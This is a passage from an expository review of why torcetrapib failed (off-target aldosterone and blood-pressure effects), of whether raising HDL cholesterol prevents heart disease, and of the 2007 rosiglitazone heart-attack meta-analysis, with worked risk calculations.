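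The role of calcium is somewhat less certain. Drugs that block calcium channels completely stopped torcetrapib from releasing the hormones, which is strong evidence that calcium is necessary. *Mechanisms underlying off-target effects of the cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitor torcetrapib* (Clerc, Stauffer and colleagues, 2010) points to one type, the L-type channel. But Funder notes that researchers could detect the rise in calcium only at doses of torcetrapib higher than those needed for maximum hormone output. Perhaps a rise too small to detect is enough.

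The link between aldosterone and blood pressure is also weaker than the list suggests. Forrest, Bloomfield and colleagues (2008), in *Torcetrapib-induced blood pressure elevation is independent of CETP inhibition*, found that torcetrapib raised both blood pressure and aldosterone in animals, but their experiments suggested that aldosterone probably did not cause the rise in pressure. Funder suggests that another adrenal hormone, endogenous ouabain, may have caused the immediate rise in blood pressure. Torcetrapib may therefore have raised blood pressure and aldosterone separately, with aldosterone adding to the pressure later by making the body retain salt.

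Torcetrapib also damages the lining of blood vessels, at least in some animals. A healthy lining releases nitric oxide, which relaxes the vessel. In *Torcetrapib impairs endothelial function in hypertension*, Simic, Hermann and colleagues (2011) gave the drug for three weeks to rats bred to develop high blood pressure. Rings of aorta from treated rats relaxed by at most 73 per cent in response to a standard chemical, compared with 83 per cent in untreated rats. The treated aortas contained 46 per cent less of the enzyme that makes nitric oxide, and about 50 per cent more endothelin, a substance that narrows blood vessels. Arteries relaxed normally in rats that also received bosentan, which blocks endothelin's receptors.

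The rats' blood pressure rose for only three days, then returned to its starting level, but their arteries were still working badly at three weeks. A patient's blood pressure readings could therefore miss much of the damage. The drug did not have these effects in rats with normal blood pressure, which may matter because more than 70 per cent of ILLUMINATE's patients had a history of high blood pressure. However, the rats received 100 mg per kilogram a day, more than a hundred times the patients' dose relative to body weight. Rats often clear drugs faster than people do, so the doses aren't directly comparable, but the size of the effect in patients remains unknown.

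### Evidence that CETP was not responsible

Several kinds of evidence suggest that torcetrapib did not raise aldosterone and blood pressure by blocking CETP. If it had, the harm would be an on-target side effect that every effective CETP inhibitor would share.

Funder reports that molecules resembling torcetrapib that do not block CETP could still make adrenal cells release aldosterone, so the cells don't need CETP inhibition to respond. Anacetrapib, a CETP inhibitor with a different structure, raised neither blood pressure nor adrenal hormones in the animal experiments of Forrest and colleagues. Duriez (2007) notes in *CETP inhibition* that in an early trial in people, anacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL cholesterol without affecting blood pressure.

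Rats have no CETP, so they provide a separate check on whether torcetrapib's harm comes from blocking it. In experiments by Simic and colleagues, torcetrapib left the rats' cholesterol unchanged, as expected, but raised their aldosterone by about a third and damaged their arteries. Connelly, Parry and colleagues found in *Torcetrapib produces endothelial dysfunction independent of cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibition* that torcetrapib impaired the vessel lining in live animals, while a different CETP inhibitor that raised HDL cholesterol by a similar amount did not.

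Human genetics provides evidence that does not depend on any drug. Some people inherit common variants of the CETP gene that make the protein slightly less active. Because the variants are inherited more or less at random, comparing people with and without them is a little like running a trial. Sofat, Hingorani and colleagues (2010) made this comparison in up to 67,687 people in *Separating the mechanism-based and off-target actions of cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. The variants raised HDL cholesterol by 0.13 mmol/L, about as much as a 10 mg dose of torcetrapib would, but changed systolic blood pressure by only 0.16 mm Hg (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.60).

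In trials, the full 60 mg dose raised systolic pressure by 4.47 mm Hg. If the effect were proportional to the dose, 10 mg would raise it by about 0.7 mm Hg, which is just outside the interval for the gene variants. Sofat and colleagues found the difference statistically significant in their own comparison. The variants are therefore evidence against a pressure effect from CETP, but they change CETP activity too little to be conclusive on their own.

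*Cholesteryl ester-transfer protein inhibitors stimulate aldosterone biosynthesis in adipocytes through Nox-dependent processes*, by Rios, Neves and colleagues, reports that torcetrapib and two other CETP inhibitors, anacetrapib and dalcetrapib, switched on the enzymes that make aldosterone in fat cells. This probably wasn't caused by blocking CETP, because the drugs had the same effect in mouse fat cells, and mice lack the CETP gene. The three drugs more likely share some other action, perhaps because they dissolve in fat and accumulate in fat cells. If so, a CETP inhibitor isn't safe merely because its structure differs from torcetrapib's, and each new one needs its own test.

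The other complication is that anacetrapib and evacetrapib, a later inhibitor, also raised blood pressure in human trials, though by less than torcetrapib, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*. *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein* describes the later drugs' effects on blood pressure and aldosterone as too small to matter clinically. Both can be true, because a trial with thousands of patients can detect a change in blood pressure that small.

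Nobody has firmly identified the molecule through which torcetrapib acts on the adrenal glands. L-type calcium channels are a plausible candidate. Researchers have also used computer models to search for proteins that the drug might fit. *Drug Discovery Using Chemical Systems Biology* proposes several receptors that regulate the hormone system controlling blood pressure, and *Drug Off-Target Effects Predicted Using Structural Analysis* proposes proteins that affect what the kidney reabsorbs, including an enzyme that makes prostaglandin I2. These are only predictions, and they differ on which protein is responsible. Still, experiments can show that a harm is off-target without identifying the molecule behind it. They only have to show that the harm occurs without CETP inhibition and that inhibiting CETP need not cause it.

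### How much of the harm does this explain?

A rough calculation can show whether the rise in blood pressure could fully explain the increase in cardiovascular events. It combines the expected harm from higher blood pressure with the expected benefit from lower LDL cholesterol, and assumes for now that HDL cholesterol has no effect.

Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by 22.4 mg/dL relative to placebo, which is 0.58 mmol/L. *Atorvastatin Safety Reappraised* gives a reduction of about 21 per cent in major vascular events for each 1 mmol/L, a figure from trials of statins. For blood pressure, assume that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg prevents about 10 per cent of major events, which is roughly what pooled trials of blood pressure drugs have found, and that raising it does the same in reverse. The expected ratio of event rates is then

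$$0.79^{0.58} \times \frac{1}{0.90^{4.5/5}} \approx 0.87 \times 1.10 \approx 0.96.$$

So torcetrapib should have reduced events by about 4 per cent, and it increased them by 25 per cent.

Both assumptions might be wrong in ways that matter. Lower LDL cholesterol takes time to bring benefits, and most patients were in ILLUMINATE for only a year or two, so perhaps they had gained little by then. The rise in blood pressure might also have done more harm than assumed. In comparisons of middle-aged people, the risk of dying from heart disease or stroke roughly doubles with each additional 20 mm Hg, which suggests that a rise of 4.5 mm Hg would increase that risk by about 17 per cent.

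| | 5 mm Hg changes events by about 10% | Risk doubles every 20 mm Hg |
|---|---|---|
| Full benefit from lower LDL cholesterol | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| No benefit yet from lower LDL cholesterol | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The trial's hazard ratio was 1.25, with a lower confidence bound of 1.09. The rise in blood pressure could account for a large part of the excess if lower LDL cholesterol had not yet helped anyone, but it explains little of the excess if lower LDL had helped as much as it does with statins. The calculation treats all major events alike, although blood pressure affects strokes more than heart attacks, and it applies averages from other groups of patients.

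Aldosterone could explain some of the gap, because it does harm besides raising blood pressure. Rader lists damage to the vessel lining, inflammation, and the movement of muscle cells within artery walls. The damage that Simic and colleagues found in rats would add to this. But nobody knows how much aldosterone rose in patients or how many heart attacks a given rise causes, so its contribution can't be estimated.

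In an unplanned analysis, the investigators also compared patients within the torcetrapib group. Among those whose potassium fell by at least 0.1 mmol/L, 1.5 per cent died, compared with 1.0 per cent of the others. Among those with larger rises in bicarbonate, 1.5 per cent died, compared with 0.9 per cent of those with smaller rises. Both results are consistent with harm from aldosterone. The blood pressure results were not, because 1.5 per cent of patients whose systolic pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died, compared with 0.9 per cent of those whose pressure rose more.

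I would not put much weight on any of these comparisons, because they group patients by changes in potassium and blood pressure, which were not randomized. People who take diuretics for a weak heart tend to have low potassium, and a failing heart can keep blood pressure from rising, so sicker patients may have ended up in the higher-risk group in each comparison regardless of the drug's effect. There were also only about 90 deaths to divide among the groups.

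In *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, a later analysis by the trial's investigators, Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012) found harm only in patients taking the lowest dose of atorvastatin, 10 mg. In that group the hazard ratio was 2.68 for death (confidence interval 1.58 to 4.54) and 1.41 for major events. Higher doses might protect blood vessels against whatever torcetrapib does to them. The pattern might equally be due to chance, since researchers who divide a trial's patients in enough ways will find some group in which a harm seems to disappear.

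*High-Density Lipoprotein* is more sceptical of the off-target explanation. It supposes that the fall in LDL cholesterol should have cut deaths by 25 per cent and the rise in HDL cholesterol by 75 per cent. It adds these to the 25 per cent increase found in the trial and concludes that an off-target effect would have had to raise deaths by about 125 per cent, which it considers very unlikely. This calculation is wrong because the 25 per cent increase was in cardiovascular events, not deaths, and because effects of this kind multiply rather than add. The larger problem is the assumption that raising HDL cholesterol prevents so many deaths. If raising it does little, an off-target effect of ordinary size is enough to explain the result, so the calculation is better evidence against the expected benefit of raising HDL cholesterol than against off-target harm.

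### The deaths that remain unexplained

High aldosterone and blood pressure mainly harm the heart, brain and blood vessels, but 20 of the 34 extra deaths with a classified cause in the torcetrapib group were not cardiovascular. Rader found these deaths much harder to explain, whether by CETP inhibition or by an off-target effect.

Some of the extra deaths may be due to chance. If torcetrapib had no effect on cancer deaths, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 would still happen about one time in seven. The split of nine infection deaths to none is more striking, since all nine would fall in the same group by luck only 1 time in 256, but a long list of causes of death is likely to include an odd result somewhere. Trials that stop early because of an alarming difference also tend to exaggerate it, since a safety board is more likely to act when luck has widened the gap. However, a split at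 least as uneven as the 40 to 20 for all non-cardiovascular deaths would happen by luck in only about one in seventy trials.

If the excess is real, CETP inhibition might partly explain it. HDL particles contribute to immune defence. For example, they bind endotoxin, a toxic component of some bacteria, and protect mice from dying of it. Blocking CETP makes the particles larger and changes the fats and proteins in them. Rader suggested that this could weaken their immune function and so raise the risk of infection or cancer, though he had no direct evidence.

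CETP inhibition could harm the arteries by trapping cholesterol in HDL. In humans, most cholesterol in HDL probably returns to the liver after CETP transfers it to LDL and similar particles. Blocking CETP could therefore raise HDL cholesterol by slowing its disposal. Mice normally have no CETP. When researchers gave them the gene, the mice moved more cholesterol from their immune cells to the liver, even though their HDL cholesterol fell. But adding CETP had the opposite effect in mice whose livers could not take up LDL properly. In people, torcetrapib did not change the amount of cholesterol products in the stool, which suggests that it neither sped up disposal nor slowed it much.

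ILLUMINATE itself contains one hint that blocking CETP was not harmful. Among patients on torcetrapib, those whose HDL cholesterol rose most had fewer major cardiovascular events. If CETP inhibition had caused the harm, the patients with the most inhibition should have done worst. But they may also have been the patients who took their pills reliably, and such people tend to be healthier in other ways. Better evidence came from later trials, in which other CETP inhibitors did not raise deaths as torcetrapib had.

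Barter and colleagues, writing before those trials, said they had evidence of an off-target effect but could not rule out harm from CETP inhibition. Kontush, Guérin and Chapman (2008), in *Spotlight on HDL-raising therapies*, took a similar position. Some recent accounts make stronger claims. *Beyond Body Weight*, for instance, attributes the deaths to changes in aldosterone, blood pressure and salt, and says CETP inhibition was not the cause. Laboratory and genetic evidence shows that torcetrapib raised aldosterone and blood pressure independently of CETP, and this probably caused some of the heart attacks and strokes. The evidence doesn't show how many, and it doesn't explain the deaths from cancer and infection.

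## Does raising HDL cholesterol prevent heart disease at all?

Torcetrapib's failure has two possible explanations. Raising HDL cholesterol might prevent heart disease, in which case the drug's effects on aldosterone and blood pressure hid the benefit, and a drug without those effects would save lives. Or HDL cholesterol might merely accompany good health (type A), in which case no drug will help anyone just by raising it. The ILLUMINATE trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the patients whose HDL cholesterol rose were also exposed to the drug's harmful effects.

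It is well established that people with more HDL cholesterol have less coronary heart disease. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss) puts the difference at about 22 per cent for 15 mg/dL more HDL cholesterol. But people who smoke, exercise little or have diabetes tend to have low HDL cholesterol, and all of these cause heart disease in other ways. Epidemiologists adjust for such differences as well as they can, but nobody knows how much of the 22 per cent would remain if the adjustment were perfect.

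### Three CETP inhibitors without torcetrapib's pressure effect

Three other drugs that block CETP went through large outcome trials, and none raised systolic pressure by much more than 1 mm Hg. Armitage and colleagues give these results, with each drug compared with a placebo:

| | Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES) | Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE) | Anacetrapib (REVEAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,871 | 12,092 | 30,449 |
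| Median follow-up | 31 months | 26 months | 49 months |
| HDL cholesterol | +27% | +132% | +104% |
| LDL cholesterol | no change | −37% | −41%, or −17% by a more accurate method |
| Apolipoprotein B | no change | −19% | −18% |
| Systolic pressure | +0.6 mm Hg | +1.2 mm Hg | +0.7 mm Hg |
| Main events, drug and placebo | 8.3% and 8.0% | 12.9% and 12.8% | 10.8% and 11.8% |
| Hazard ratio | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

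Dalcetrapib is the weakest of the drugs but the cleanest test of raising HDL cholesterol, because it changed almost nothing else. Armitage and colleagues guess that a short trial would show about half of the benefit implied by the correlation, or 11 per cent fewer events for a rise of 15 mg/dL. The actual rise was about 11 mg/dL (27 per cent of 42 mg/dL), so 8 or 9 per cent is a fairer expectation. The confidence interval excludes any reduction above 7 per cent, so the trial contradicts the prediction only narrowly. Armitage and colleagues call the trial inconclusive, partly because all its patients had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina, and early repeat events in such patients may not respond to changes in blood fats.

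The evacetrapib result is harder to reconcile with the idea that raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease. The drug raised HDL cholesterol by about 60 mg/dL, which would correspond to roughly 60 per cent less coronary disease if the correlation held at such high levels. It probably flattens there, so the full reduction was unlikely, but the investigators found no reduction and stopped the trial for futility.

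Only anacetrapib reduced events, preventing a heart attack, a coronary death or an operation to reopen an artery in about one patient in 100 over four years. Merck, the manufacturer, did not apply for approval. The drug builds up in body fat, and researchers could still detect it in some people's blood four years after they stopped taking it.

### Why researchers credit anacetrapib's benefit to LDL

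Every LDL particle carries one molecule of apolipoprotein B, and so does every VLDL particle. Measuring this protein therefore counts the particles that can leave cholesterol in artery walls. Non-HDL cholesterol, which is total cholesterol minus HDL, measures how much cholesterol those particles contain. Anacetrapib reduced it by 17 mg/dL, or 0.44 mmol/L. At the statin trials' rate of 21 per cent fewer events per 1 mmol/L, the expected ratio of event rates is

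$$0.79^{0.44} \approx 0.90.$$

The investigators found almost exactly this 10 per cent reduction, which leaves little effect to attribute to HDL cholesterol. If the 22 per cent correlation were entirely causal, a rise of about 42 mg/dL should have halved the event rate by itself. Even half of that benefit would be well outside the trial's confidence interval, which extends only to a 15 per cent reduction.

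The explanation depends on trusting apolipoprotein B over the usual LDL test, which misleads in patients on these drugs. Laboratories often estimate LDL cholesterol with the Friedewald equation:

$$\text{LDL} = \text{total cholesterol} - \text{HDL} - \frac{\text{triglycerides}}{5}\quad(\text{in mg/dL}).$$

The last term stands for the cholesterol in VLDL, and it assumes a fixed ratio of triglyceride to cholesterol. Blocking CETP changes that ratio, because VLDL keeps more of its triglyceride and receives less cholesterol. If a patient has 125 mg/dL of triglycerides, the equation subtracts 25. If her VLDL now holds only 15 mg/dL of cholesterol, the estimate for LDL is 10 too low. That is a large error in patients like REVEAL's, whose LDL cholesterol averaged 61 mg/dL before they took the drug. Direct chemical tests also read too low. When the REVEAL investigators spun the VLDL out of some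 samples before measuring, the fall in LDL cholesterol was 17 per cent instead of 41 per cent.

ACCELERATE fits this account less well. Armitage and colleagues would have expected about 9 per cent fewer events from the fall in apolipoprotein B. That figure is at the edge of the trial's confidence interval, although they describe it as comfortably inside. The trial may have been too short to show the expected benefit, since REVEAL's patients benefited little during the first two years and ACCELERATE lasted only slightly longer than that.

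The correction also applies to torcetrapib. Its 25 per cent fall in LDL cholesterol was calculated with the Friedewald equation, and apolipoprotein B fell by only 15 per cent. Based on the smaller figure, lowering LDL should have reduced events by about 7 per cent instead of 13, so the rise in blood pressure had less benefit to cancel.

### Obicetrapib, a CETP inhibitor sold as an LDL drug

The newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, reflects the companies' shift from raising HDL cholesterol to lowering LDL cholesterol. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), presents it as a treatment for high LDL cholesterol. The European Commission approved it for that purpose in September 2026, based on trials in which it lowered LDL cholesterol by up to 40 per cent.

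PREVAIL, the outcome trial of obicetrapib, has no results yet. It enrolled more than 9,500 people with cardiovascular disease, and in November 2026 NewAmsterdam Pharma said it expected an interim result in the first quarter of 2027. If the safety board does not stop the trial then, it will continue to the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*. The company has also changed the main outcome to count all operations to reopen arteries instead of only urgent ones, which adds events and so makes an effect easier to detect.

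The evidence on obicetrapib so far comes from trials that its maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma, designed mainly to measure cholesterol. In the company's *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), apolipoprotein B fell by 21.7 per cent on the drug and 3.6 per cent on placebo, a difference of 18 points, the same as anacetrapib's. Yet in one of these trials, BROADWAY, patients on obicetrapib had 21 per cent fewer major events within a year. This seems too large and too soon to come from the fall in apolipoprotein B, since even statins have only about half their effect in the first year. Luck is a likely reason, though the drug may also help in some other way. PREVAIL can show whether the drug works, but because obicetrapib changes both LDL and HDL cholesterol, a good result would not show that raising HDL cholesterol helps.

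### Niacin and infusions of HDL protein

Niacin raises HDL cholesterol at high doses without acting on CETP, so niacin trials are a partly independent test of whether raising HDL prevents heart disease. In the AIM-HIGH trial, 3,414 people with cardiovascular disease took a statin and either niacin or placebo. The investigators adjusted the other drugs to keep LDL cholesterol similar in both groups, so that any difference in outcome would come mainly from HDL. HDL cholesterol rose from 35 to 42 mg/dL on niacin and to 38 on placebo. After three years, 16.4 per cent of patients on niacin and 16.2 per cent on placebo had had a major event (hazard ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.21). However, the HDL difference between the groups was only 4 mg/dL, and the trial could easily have missed the small benefit that would be expected from it.

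HPS2-THRIVE was much larger, with 25,673 patients. It combined niacin with laropiprant, a drug that reduces the flushing niacin causes. The combination raised HDL cholesterol by 6 mg/dL and lowered LDL cholesterol by 10 mg/dL. The rate of major vascular events was 4 per cent lower, which could be due to chance (ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.03). The fall in LDL cholesterol alone would be expected to reduce events by about 6 per cent. If raising HDL cholesterol also gave the benefit that its correlation with heart disease implies, the total reduction would be about 15 per cent, which is outside the confidence interval. However, niacin also caused serious bleeding, infections and problems with diabetes, so one could argue, as with torcetrapib, that a separate harm cancelled a benefit from HDL.

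In the AEGIS-II trial, 18,219 patients who had just had a heart attack received four weekly infusions of either placebo or apolipoprotein A-I, the main protein of HDL. Apolipoprotein A-I infusions greatly increase the blood's ability to draw cholesterol out of cells. Within 90 days, 4.8 per cent of patients on apolipoprotein A-I and 5.2 per cent on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death (hazard ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.81 to 1.05). A small benefit is possible, but four weeks of treatment is weak evidence about the effect of better HDL over a lifetime.

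### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

Mendelian randomisation, the method that Sofat and colleagues used to study CETP and blood pressure, can also show the effects of lifelong higher HDL cholesterol. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random. A variant that raises HDL cholesterol should therefore be about equally common among smokers and non-smokers, and among rich and poor people. If HDL cholesterol protects the heart, people who inherit the variant should have fewer heart attacks, in proportion to how much it raises their HDL cholesterol.

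The best-known test is by Voight and colleagues (2012). They studied a variant of LIPG, the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6 per cent of people carry it, and it raises their HDL cholesterol by about 0.29 standard deviations, as *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* reports. In ordinary comparisons of people, one standard deviation more HDL cholesterol goes with an odds ratio for heart attack of 0.62 (a steeper estimate than that of Armitage and colleagues). The variant should therefore give an odds ratio of

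$$0.62^{0.29} \approx 0.87.$$

The comparison included 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not (*High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox*). The odds ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11 (*CANHEART*). Voight and colleagues then combined 14 common variants that affect HDL cholesterol into a score. An increase of one standard deviation in HDL cholesterol from these variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), which is compatible with no effect but also with a fairly large one. The same method did detect LDL cholesterol's effect, with an odds ratio of 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69), so it can detect causal effects.

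Larger data have not supported the LIPG result. Thomas and colleagues, in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, compared 122,733 people with coronary disease and 424,528 without it, and found an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) for the same variant. This is inside the interval Voight and colleagues reported and close to the 0.87 they expected if HDL cholesterol were protective.

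Variants of two other genes, LCAT and LIPC, also raise HDL cholesterol, but people who carry them have *more* coronary disease, as *Genetic evidence for independent causal relationships* reports. If the amount of HDL cholesterol protected people, it shouldn't matter which gene raised it. A more natural reading is that each of the three genes affects the arteries in its own way and also happens to raise HDL cholesterol.

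The main weakness of Mendelian randomisation is that a variant can affect the heart by a route that doesn't pass through the marker. Surrogates have a similar weakness, because a drug can do the same. The LIPG variant, for instance, also raises the level of triglyceride-rich particles, according to *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins*. These particles probably promote heart disease, so the increase would hide some of the variant's benefit.

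Variants of the CETP gene mimic the drugs more closely. The few people who carry a copy that makes no working protein have HDL cholesterol 22.6 mg/dL higher, LDL cholesterol 12.2 mg/dL lower, and odds of coronary disease about 30 per cent lower than people without one. In more than 150,000 people in China, Millwood and colleagues studied variants that raised HDL cholesterol but did not lower LDL cholesterol. These variants were not clearly associated with fewer major vascular events (odds ratio 0.97, 0.91 to 1.04). Armitage and colleagues conclude that CETP variants protect the heart only when they also lower apolipoprotein B.

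### Was CETP the wrong target, or were the drugs bad?

Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues disagree with part of this in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*. They combined 15 trials of CETP inhibitors with genetic data on people who naturally make less CETP. They reasoned that if CETP were a bad target, all the drugs should fail in the same way. Instead, torcetrapib raised the odds of death by 56 per cent and evacetrapib appeared to lower them by 16 per cent (confidence interval 0.71 to 1.00). In the genetic data, people with less CETP also had slightly lower blood pressure, which is further evidence that torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure was off-target.

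They blame the individual drugs: torcetrapib had off-target effects, dalcetrapib was too weak, and the evacetrapib trial was too short. In their genetic analysis, each microgram per millilitre less CETP in the blood was associated with 5 per cent lower odds of coronary disease, but also with 31 per cent higher odds of age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. If the drugs also cause macular degeneration, that would be an on-target side effect.

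More controversially, Schmidt and colleagues credit HDL cholesterol with part of the benefit. In a genetic model that included both HDL and LDL cholesterol, they found an odds ratio for coronary disease of 0.85 per standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol, after adjusting for LDL. But the method assumes that the model includes every way CETP affects coronary disease, and all the variants come from one small stretch of DNA, where a single variant can change several blood fats at once. HDL cholesterol responds most strongly to CETP, so it may be acting as a marker of CETP activity in the model, and the effect attributed to it may have another cause. As a rough check, anacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by nearly three standard deviations in REVEAL, which at 0.85 each would mean well over 30 per cent fewer events, but the trial found 9 per cent fewer.

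CETP inhibition may also help by routes that involve neither HDL nor LDL cholesterol. *Anacetrapib, a New CETP Inhibitor* reports that 5.3 per cent of patients on anacetrapib in REVEAL developed diabetes, compared with 6 per cent on placebo. Obicetrapib lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, by about a third. Genetic studies had long suggested that lipoprotein(a) causes heart disease, and the first outcome trial of a drug aimed at it, pelacarsen, reported results in November 2026. The drug lowered the particle by 78 per cent in more than 8,300 patients, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. Obicetrapib is therefore less likely to help by lowering lipoprotein(a), at least within a few years.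 The result is also a reason for caution about genetic evidence in general, because genes act from birth and a drug usually starts after decades of disease.

### Does the kind of HDL matter?

The most serious remaining argument that HDL protects against heart disease is that blood tests measure the wrong property of it. HDL particles differ in size and in the proteins they carry, and the amount of cholesterol inside them may be a poor measure of how well they remove cholesterol from artery walls.

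Some evidence suggests that only some kinds of HDL protect against heart disease. Researchers at Harvard separated HDL that carries a protein called apolipoprotein C3 from HDL that doesn't. People with more HDL lacking the protein had less coronary disease, while people with more HDL carrying it had, if anything, slightly more. But these people also differed in other ways, as they did in the studies that first made HDL cholesterol look like a good target. Apolipoprotein C3 also slows the removal of triglyceride-rich particles from the blood, so HDL that carries it may be a sign of that problem and do no harm itself.

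If some kinds of HDL do protect arteries, HDL could still be a target for treatment. But total HDL cholesterol, the measurement Pfizer relied on, would remain a poor surrogate, because a drug could raise it without increasing the protective kind.

### How far torcetrapib was a type A failure

If torcetrapib's only problem had been type D, a harm by a separate route, the CETP inhibitors without that harm should have prevented heart attacks in proportion to their large effects on HDL cholesterol. But evacetrapib had no detectable effect on heart attacks, and anacetrapib's small benefit matches its effect on LDL. If the only problem had been type A, torcetrapib would have been useless but harmless, much like dalcetrapib. Type A explains the missing benefit, and type D explains at least some of the extra heart attacks and strokes.

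The size of torcetrapib's harm also suggests that raising HDL cholesterol does not prevent heart disease. If the correlation between the two were entirely causal, the drug's rise of about 34 mg/dL in HDL cholesterol should have cut events by more than 40 per cent. Its other effects would then have had to more than double the event rate to produce the 25 per cent increase in the trial. If raising HDL cholesterol does nothing, those other effects had to raise the rate by only about a third, after allowing for the drug's effect on LDL. That is still more than the drug's rise of about 5 mm Hg in systolic pressure would normally cause, but aldosterone's other effects and chance could plausibly make up the difference.

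## Did rosiglitazone cause heart attacks, and by what route?

Rosiglitazone causes heart failure and broken bones, which few researchers now dispute. Both harms come from activating the same receptor through which the drug lowers glucose, so they are not off-target effects. It is less certain whether the drug causes heart attacks. Most analyses find slightly more of them among patients taking it, but the trials recorded so few that the result depends on which trials an analysis includes and how it combines them.

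### How rosiglitazone lowers glucose

In type 2 diabetes, muscle, liver and fat respond weakly to insulin, the hormone that makes cells take glucose out of the blood. Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, makes these tissues respond more strongly. Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone belong to a small class of pills, the thiazolidinediones, that bind to PPAR-gamma, a receptor in the cell nucleus that switches genes on and off.

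PPAR-gamma is most abundant in fat tissue, where it controls the growth of new fat cells. The usual explanation of rosiglitazone's effect is that activating this receptor makes fat tissue take up more fatty acids from the blood, so less fat collects in muscle and liver, where it interferes with insulin. But the kidneys, bones and blood vessels also have PPAR-gamma, and the drug reaches all of them. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, point out that drugs of this kind activate or suppress dozens of genes, and that nobody knows what most of those genes' products do.

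The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered glucose and HbA1c. The trials behind the approval were too small to show whether it prevented complications of diabetes such as cardiovascular disease, which causes more than 65 per cent of deaths in people with the condition. European regulators rejected the drug in 1999. They accepted it in 2000, but only for patients without heart failure whose other treatments had failed or were unsuitable, and asked GSK to run a trial of cardiovascular outcomes. In 2006 that trial was still running, and annual sales had reached about $3.3 billion (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*).

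### The 2007 meta-analysis

Nissen and Wolski, both at the Cleveland Clinic, collected randomised trials that lasted more than 24 weeks and recorded heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, including many unpublished trials that GSK had summarised on a public website. They found 48 trials and dropped six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease. In the other 42, with 27,843 patients, the odds ratio on rosiglitazone was 1.43 for a heart attack (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74).

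The raw counts look odd next to that result. There were 86 heart attacks among the 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55 per cent) and 72 among the 12,283 in the control groups (0.59 per cent), so the drug groups had slightly *fewer* per person. This isn't a mistake. The trials differed greatly in how risky their patients were and in how they divided them, and simply adding up the patients mixes the effect of the drug with those differences. In an invented example, the drug raises the risk in every trial:

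| | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Short trials in low-risk patients | 30 of 10,000 (0.30%) | 10 of 5,000 (0.20%) |
| One long trial | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Added together | 60 of 11,500 (0.52%) | 55 of 8,000 (0.69%) |

The total makes the drug look protective because the long trial, where most heart attacks happen, has twice as many people in the control group as on the drug. The real trials were also unevenly split. ADOPT, a long trial of diabetes pills, had 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone and 2,895 on other drugs, while most of the smaller trials had more patients on rosiglitazone.

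Nissen and Wolski avoided this trap by comparing patients only with others in the same trial. They used a method that the statistician Richard Peto developed. For each trial, it takes the number of events in the drug group, $O$, and subtracts the number $E$ that one would expect if the drug did nothing, which is the trial's total events $m$ multiplied by the share of patients $p$ who took the drug. Then it adds up these differences:

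$$\ln(\text{odds ratio}) \approx \frac{\sum (O - E)}{\sum m\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

In the invented example, the short trials had 40 events and two thirds of their patients took the drug, so $E$ is 26.7 and the excess is 3.3. The long trial had 75 events and one third of its patients took the drug, so $E$ is 25 and the excess is 5. The formula gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, which is in line with the two trials. With this method, Nissen and Wolski did not change their result by dropping the trials with no events, because $m$ is zero in such a trial and it adds nothing to the top or the bottom of the fraction.

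The same formula, applied to the published confidence interval, gives only about 13 more heart attacks than expected in the rosiglitazone groups, in trials with nearly 28,000 patients in total. If four or five of the 86 heart attacks in those groups had been misdiagnosed, the interval would probably have included 1. Such errors were quite possible because most of the trials had no independent committee to confirm the reported heart attacks.

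Uneven dropout may have biased the result against rosiglitazone. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2007), in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes*, note that more control patients left these trials because their glucose was too high. Patients who leave early have less time in which a heart attack would be recorded, so the control groups may look safer than they were. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a similar set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. In 66 per cent of them, the dropout rate was higher among control patients than among rosiglitazone patients.

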